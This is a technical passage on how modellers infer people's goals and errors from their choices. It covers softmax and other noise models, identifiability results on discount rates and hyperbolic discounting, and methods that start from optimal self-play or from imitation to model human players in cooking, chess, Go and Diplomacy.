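The modeller learns almost nothing from watching the most far-sighted driver. Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. If everyone prefers tea to coffee but by different amounts, perfect choosers all take tea every time, so their choices don't show how strong each person's preference is. Softmax choosers sometimes take coffee, and they do so more often when their preference for tea is weaker.

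The modeller doesn't need to know the bias exactly. In many of the simulations, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still beat softmax. Assuming one kind of short-sightedness could even work when the simulated person had another. But Chan and colleagues gave each simulated person a single bias that they chose, whereas real people have several at once and the modeller doesn't know which ones.

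### Which errors in the model are tolerable

Skalse and Abate studied the same question mathematically, asking which errors in the choice model would still let a modeller with unlimited data rank all possible policies in the right order. For step-level softmax and the causal entropy model, the only such error is a wrong precision. For a model in which people never make mistakes, no such error exists, except in trivial tasks.

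A wrong precision does no harm here because it only rescales the inferred payoffs, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. The driver's case was different because the payoff difference was fixed and the modeller had data from only ten trips.

A modeller who only wants to know the best policy can tolerate a less accurate model of people's errors. Inferring values from choices with step-level softmax gives the highest value in each state to the action a person takes most often, so the inferred best policy is correct as long as that action is the best one. In chess positions where most players find the sound move, the method works even if softmax describes their errors badly. In the Monty Hall problem, it would wrongly recommend staying, because most people stay even though switching wins more often.

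This would not show up in how well the model fits. Skalse and Abate note that if the payoffs are unknown, step-level softmax can reproduce any behaviour in which people take every action at least occasionally. Haile and colleagues raised the same difficulty about quantal response equilibrium, except that there the errors are adjustable instead of the payoffs.

The most discouraging theorems concern the *discount rate*, which measures how much a payoff one step later is worth compared with the same payoff now. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the assumed rate can lead to very large errors in the inferred payoffs. Suppose a person discounts at 0.99, but the modeller assumes 0.98. Entering a certain room brings 9,800 points immediately, and leaving it on the next step costs 10,000. At a rate of 0.98, the later cost is worth 9,800 points now, so the two cancel and the modeller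 can add them to the inferred payoffs without changing the predicted behaviour. At the true rate, the cost is worth 9,900 points now, so the visit loses the person 100 points, which may outweigh everything they care about.

The problem in this example comes from huge payoffs that almost cancel, and a modeller who assumes moderate payoffs would rule most of them out. The theorems describe the worst case over all possible payoffs, so they don't show how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate prove similar results for small errors about how actions lead to outcomes and small errors in the observed behaviour. They add that the proof about observed behaviour relies on people being almost indifferent between all outcomes, which is probably rare.

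People may not have a constant discount rate at all. Many experiments suggest that they discount *hyperbolically*, giving a payoff *t* steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + *t*). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising on the next step costs 16, and the benefits on the step after that are worth 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth

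$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

so the person joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. A modeller who assumes a constant discount rate and no errors would have to conclude that she enjoys paying for memberships.

Such reversals can occur with every form of discounting except a constant rate. The optimal policy for this person is unclear, because her judgement before joining conflicts with her judgement afterwards. Skalse and Abate show that even unlimited observations of how people behave when they discount in these ways don't generally provide enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. So a better model of discounting can remove one source of error and still leave the person's goal undetermined.

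### Softmax and risk aversion

Economists often infer how much people dislike risk by fitting softmax to their choices between gambles. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) identifies a flaw in this method. The standard models can predict that a more risk-averse person will take a risky option more often, when she should take it less often.

Suppose people choose between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. A common formula for the utility of *x* dollars is

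$$u(x) = \frac{1-e^{-rx}}{r}$$

where *r* measures risk aversion, and *u*(*x*) = *x* when *r* is zero. With a precision of 2, softmax predicts the following choices:

| Risk aversion *r* | Certain amount she values as much as the gamble | Takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | 88% |
| 0.1 | $3.80 | 43% |
| 0.4 | $1.69 | 18% |
| 1 | $0.69 | 28% |
| 5 | $0.14 | 45% |

When *r* is high, the formula assigns nearly equal utilities to all but the smallest amounts. The $4 is still better than the gamble, but by so little that softmax predicts almost random choice. Someone who values the gamble at $0.69 takes it 28% of the time, and so does someone who values it at $3.13. Even an economist who knows the precision can't tell from this rate whether a person is extremely or mildly cautious.

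Apesteguia and Ballester show that estimates of patience can have the same problem. They recommend putting the noise in the preference itself, so that a person's risk aversion varies from one choice to the next and she always takes the option that is best for her at that moment. In this example she takes the gamble whenever *r* is below about 0.08, so if she becomes more cautious overall, she can only take it less often.

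### Whether to keep the simple model

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think researchers should look for alternatives to softmax. People give too much weight to losses and misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and many everyday problems are too hard for anyone to solve optimally. Researchers could add known biases to the model, but they might leave out an important one. Learning the biases from behaviour brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because researchers then can't tell a bias from a strange goal.

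Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest restricting the possible errors by assuming that people make good use of limited time and computing power, an approach they call *resource rationality*. They also raise a more basic objection that no model of errors would resolve. Someone torn between a career abroad and staying near her parents may have no single numerical scale on which to rank the two, so there may be no payoff for the modeller to infer.

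The best argument for softmax is that it has few ways of explaining a choice as a mistake. Each extra explanation makes the choice weaker evidence about the person's goal. If the model of the driver allows for habit and short-sightedness as well as random slips, her seven motorway trips may be almost no evidence of whether she prefers speed. A richer model therefore needs separate evidence, such as how people behave when they are assigned a goal. When researchers have such evidence of a particular bias, Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that they should include the bias in the model, even if they know its strength only roughly. Without such evidence, softmax with a deliberately low precision is a reasonable choice for small amounts of data, but with a lot of data it will still assign high probability to the wrong goal if people's errors are systematic.

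Shah and colleagues (2019) tried a compromise in which a program starts with a planner close to noisy optimality, then learns the person's biases from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann called this a promising first try, but according to Chan and colleagues, it improved very little on softmax. Shah and colleagues blamed the learned planner, which was less reliable than exact planning.

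## Using optimal play as the starting point for a model of people

Shah and colleagues' program had to learn a person's biases and goals at the same time. Learning the biases is easier when the goal is known, as in a game with a score. A modeller can then work out optimal play first and use data from people only to correct it. Yang and colleagues built their model of the cooks in Overcooked this way.

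### From self-play to a model of people

The method has three steps:

1. Train a neural network to play with a copy of itself, on randomly generated kitchens that keep changing, until it plays near-optimally.
2. Copy its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, into a second network of the same shape.
3. Train the second network on records of people playing, so that it gives more probability to the actions they took. Stop when its predictions on other records start to get worse.

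Step 3 is *behaviour cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation learning. It normally starts from random weights, so the network has to learn what a pot is for and how people differ from ideal cooks from the same few records. This is a lot to learn, because the network's input is 910 numbers describing the whole kitchen. Yang and colleagues argue that human data is too scarce to use for teaching the basics, which the network can learn through self-play without any people. In one version they also froze every layer except the last, so the human data could change only how the network turns its summary of the kitchen into action probabilities.

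### Starting weights as a prior

A network with random weights tends to spread its probability over all the actions. Yang and colleagues therefore treat random weights as a prior belief that people act randomly. Training changes the weights gradually, so a network trained only briefly stays close to where it began, much as a belief updated by Bayes' rule stays close to the prior when there is little data. On this view, starting from a copy of the optimal weights replaces a bad prior with a better one.

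A much simpler model shows what "better" requires. Suppose a person in one state takes action *a* with probability *p*ₐ. The modeller starts from a guess *q*, counts it as *m* observations, and then averages it with *n* real observations. The expected sum of squared errors in the forecast is

$$\frac{m^2\sum_a (q_a-p_a)^2 + n\left(1-\sum_a p_a^2\right)}{(m+n)^2}$$

Only the first sum depends on the guess, so the optimal policy is a better starting point than the random one exactly when people's behaviour is closer to it in squared distance. With two actions, this requires people to take the better one more than 75% of the time.

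Suppose *m* is 10 and someone takes the better action 80% of the time. After ten observations, the expected error is 0.028 from the optimal start and 0.053 from the random start. After 1,000 observations, the two errors differ by 3%. If the person instead takes the better action 60% of the time, the expected error after ten observations is more than five times as large from the optimal start as from the random start.

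The analogy between weights and priors is loose in several ways. A prior spreads belief over many possible policies, as in Laidlaw and Dragan's model, while a set of weights defines a single policy. A modeller who knows nothing about a player and one who is convinced the player picks at random both start by giving every action equal probability. But the first learns quickly from a few repeated choices, while the second barely changes their forecast. A random network's output doesn't show which of these beliefs the network represents.

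The influence of the starting weights also isn't fixed, because how far the network moves from them depends on the size and number of the training steps. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) shows that this influence can be weak. Its programs learned to imitate people and then trained for a higher payoff, with a penalty for departing from the imitated policy. When the penalty was zero or very small, they moved far from the human-like strategies they had learned.

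Finally, a near-optimal network contains knowledge of the game as well as a policy. The copied weights could therefore help to model even someone who plays terribly, since a saboteur who hides the onions also needs to know where they are. If the copied weights work better than random ones, that does not show that people are close to optimal.

### The experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the method on simulated people. Their main simulated cook picks its next task greedily, plans how to complete it, and takes the first step of the plan. It waits instead with probability one half, and makes no other errors. They paired this program with itself for one game on each of 40 kitchen layouts and used the records for step 3. They then tested the models in five other kitchens, which ranged from easiest to hardest as measured by the scores near-optimal programs could reach in them.

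| Starting weights | Score when paired with itself in the test kitchens | Log loss in training | Log loss in the test kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Zero in all five | 1.34 | 1.60 |
| Near-optimal | Much nearer to the simulated people's | 1.09 | 1.70 |
| Near-optimal, with only the last layer free to change | Somewhat higher, especially in harder kitchens | 1.23 | 1.61 |

The models that started from random weights began some of the right tasks but got stuck before delivering any soup. The near-optimal program was also a bad model, because it scored far above the simulated people. It never waits, while real people wait more than half the time.

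The models had almost the same loss despite playing so differently because the one that started from random weights gave too much probability to waiting, the most common action. This kept its loss low but made it useless at cooking. The models that started from optimal play gave waiting a more realistic probability.

On the published figures, none of the three models predicted moves well in new kitchens. All three had higher losses than a forecast that ignores the kitchen and always gives 50% to waiting and 10% to each of the other five actions. That forecast would have a loss of at most 1.50, because the simulated cook waits at least half the time. A forecaster who knew the cook's plan would have a loss of about 0.69. The test losses are therefore poor evidence about which model represented the cooks best.

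The simple averaging model would also predict the slightly higher loss of the unfrozen optimal start, because the simulated cook, like real players, is closer in squared distance to random play than to optimal play. The optimal start improved the score, which depends on whether the model can finish a task.

The frozen version did well even though the human data could change only its last layer, which suggests that much of the benefit came from what the network had learned about kitchens. But the last layer also started from optimal play, so the result doesn't show how much came from knowledge of the game and how much from assuming that people play roughly optimally. Keeping the earlier layers and starting the last one from random weights would help to separate the two.

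### Partners for the simulated people

Yang and colleagues then used each model as a training partner for a program that learned to earn the highest joint score with it. When they paired these programs with the original simulated cook, the ones trained with the improved models did best in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes only slightly. These programs kept out of the cook's way, while the self-play program often forced it to change course.

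The self-play program still did better than the one trained with the random-start model, because a simulated person who plays too well is a better training partner than one who never finishes a soup.

The study's main limit is that it used simulated people, so it doesn't test whether real people act closer to optimal than to random. The simulated cook follows a sensible plan whenever it moves, so in an important sense it satisfies this assumption by design. Yang and colleagues argue that the cook shouldn't favour their method because its score is far from optimal, but it loses points mainly by waiting. They report similar preliminary results with two other simulated cooks that also made softmax errors in their movements and choice of task. These errors are still deviations from a good plan, so the cooks don't represent people who have misunderstood the task.

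The simulated cook is also a weak substitute for real players. Its log loss on their recorded actions was 1.62. The forecast that ignores the kitchen would do better, with a loss of about 1.4 on people who wait 55% of the time. Laidlaw and Dragan's study is better evidence about people, because its near-optimal prior predicted their recorded actions about as well as imitation did.

### Assuming that the partner is optimal

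A modeller with no human data can treat people as optimal. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this is fairly safe in competitive games and risky in cooperative ones. In their competitive example, a program chooses the branch that would earn it 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the opponent makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In their cooperative example, the program aims for an outcome worth 8 to both players, but its partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

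In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that has planned for the best possible opponent can't do worse against a weaker one. This guarantee doesn't hold when the players work together, because a partner's mistakes can lower the score they share. Suppose a program controls one of two cooks. Passing onions across a counter earns the team 8 points if the other cook picks them up and 1 if not, while carrying them around the counter earns 5 either way. Passing is better on average only if the other cook picks them up more than 57% of the time, but a program that assumes its partner plays optimally will pass them however often the partner fails to pick them up.

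Carroll and colleagues tested this with 60 people, each of whom played in five kitchens with one type of program. The program that had trained with an imitation model of people beat the programs that had trained only with other programs in three kitchens, and did about as well as the better of them in the other two. In one kitchen, the self-play program had learned to use only one of the two pots, and it stood waiting for soup from that pot while the person filled the other one.

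The advantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned to work around the programs' habits, for example by stepping aside for a cook that kept to one route. This helped the self-play programs most, because their habits were the strangest. Assuming optimal play can therefore do less damage with real people, who partly adapt to the program, than with simulated people whose behaviour is fixed.

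A bad model of people can also be worse than none. A planning program got stuck in loops when it relied on an imitation model that differed from its simulated partner.

### Starting from people and searching for better moves

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, worked in the opposite direction, first training a network to imitate people and then searching for actions with a higher payoff while penalising departures from the imitated policy. In games with simultaneous moves, their method uses Ortega and Braun's trade-off between payoff and the penalty for departing from a default policy, with the default learned from people. If every player's default is the random policy, the method leads to a quantal response equilibrium. For chess and Go, they used a standard search program, which makes a similar trade-off with a slightly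 different penalty.

The table gives the share of human moves that they predicted correctly. The chess models are versions of Maia.

| Players | Imitation alone | With search, best setting | With search, weakest pull towards imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
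| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A little search made the models stronger and more human-like, and it improved predictions more for stronger chess players. Jacob and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger players plan more deeply. Too much search made the predictions worse than imitation alone.

Carlson's *Matilda* shows the same trend among much stronger players. Adding engine evaluations to Maia-3 reduced log loss by 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 12% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 22% for those rated above 3000.

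The results were different in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete and cooperate. Search improved the score by a factor of 1.4 but did not change how well the program predicted people. Programs that had learned mainly by playing for a high score predicted people badly, with accuracies of 29% and 38%. In a game with many possible alliances and conventions, strong play can be quite different from human play.

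### When each starting point should win

The designs differ in where the model starts and what then changes it:

| Starting point | What changes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Payoffs | Quantal response equilibrium |
| Random weights | Records of people | Ordinary behaviour cloning |
| Optimal play | Nothing | Self-play partners in Carroll and colleagues |
| Optimal play | Records of people | Yang and colleagues |
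| Imitated people | Payoffs | Jacob and colleagues |

Optimal play should be the better starting point when human records are scarce, self-play takes little compute, and the model has to work in places where nobody has recorded people. Imitation can do badly with little data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), an imitation model trained on ten minutes of human driving collided 32% of the time when the other cars replayed recorded human trips.

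A model that imitates people should be a better starting point than optimal play when there are plenty of records of human play, especially if several conventions work equally well. Programs that have learned together to drive on the left are optimal with each other, but their behavior doesn't help predict people who drive on the right. Adding a search for higher payoffs to the imitation model makes sense if people plan ahead and the model doesn't capture all of their planning.

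Neither approach suits a problem like Monty Hall. A model that starts from optimal play would begin by predicting that people switch, and a search for higher payoffs would move a model towards switching even if it correctly predicted that people stay. In such cases the modeller should rely on the records alone.

Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using their model, instead of ordinary imitation, as the policy that the search stays close to. Optimal play would make up for scarce data, human records would correct the model, and search would restore any planning lost in the correction.

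### Recent tests with real people

To test directly whether starting from optimal play helps, researchers could train two networks on the same small set of real human games, one starting from random weights and the other from weights learned in self-play. They could then compare how well the networks predict other people in new kitchens. Recent studies with real people have tested related ideas instead.

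In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might produce better partners for people if one program had to learn many kitchens, because it would need more general strategies. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) supports this. Its program trained only with itself, on kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. With real people, it achieved better cooperation scores than programs trained with a population of different partners. Yang and colleagues also trained their near-optimal network on many kitchens, so this part of their method may be useful even without human data.

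Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined many kitchens with many partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained several programs by self-play and saved copies from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new program to cooperate with all of these copies. The early copies play worse than the late ones, so the new program has to work with partners of varying skill and can't rely on near-optimal play.

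Seventy-three people played with this program and five others in two kitchens. The new program earned the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It had never trained in these two kitchens, whereas four of the others had. But none of the six learned from records of people, so the test doesn't show whether human data would have helped. The test also measured how well the teams cooked, and a program can become a good partner by training with simulated cooks that don't closely resemble people, as long as they prepare it for what people do.

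Evidence from real people also supports starting with imitation. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told what the finished house should look like. Their best models of human builders combined imitation with the kind of search Jacob and colleagues had proposed. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than on their own, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It was also much more helpful than an assistant that had learned mainly by imitation. But the two assistants differed in their whole training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model of people.
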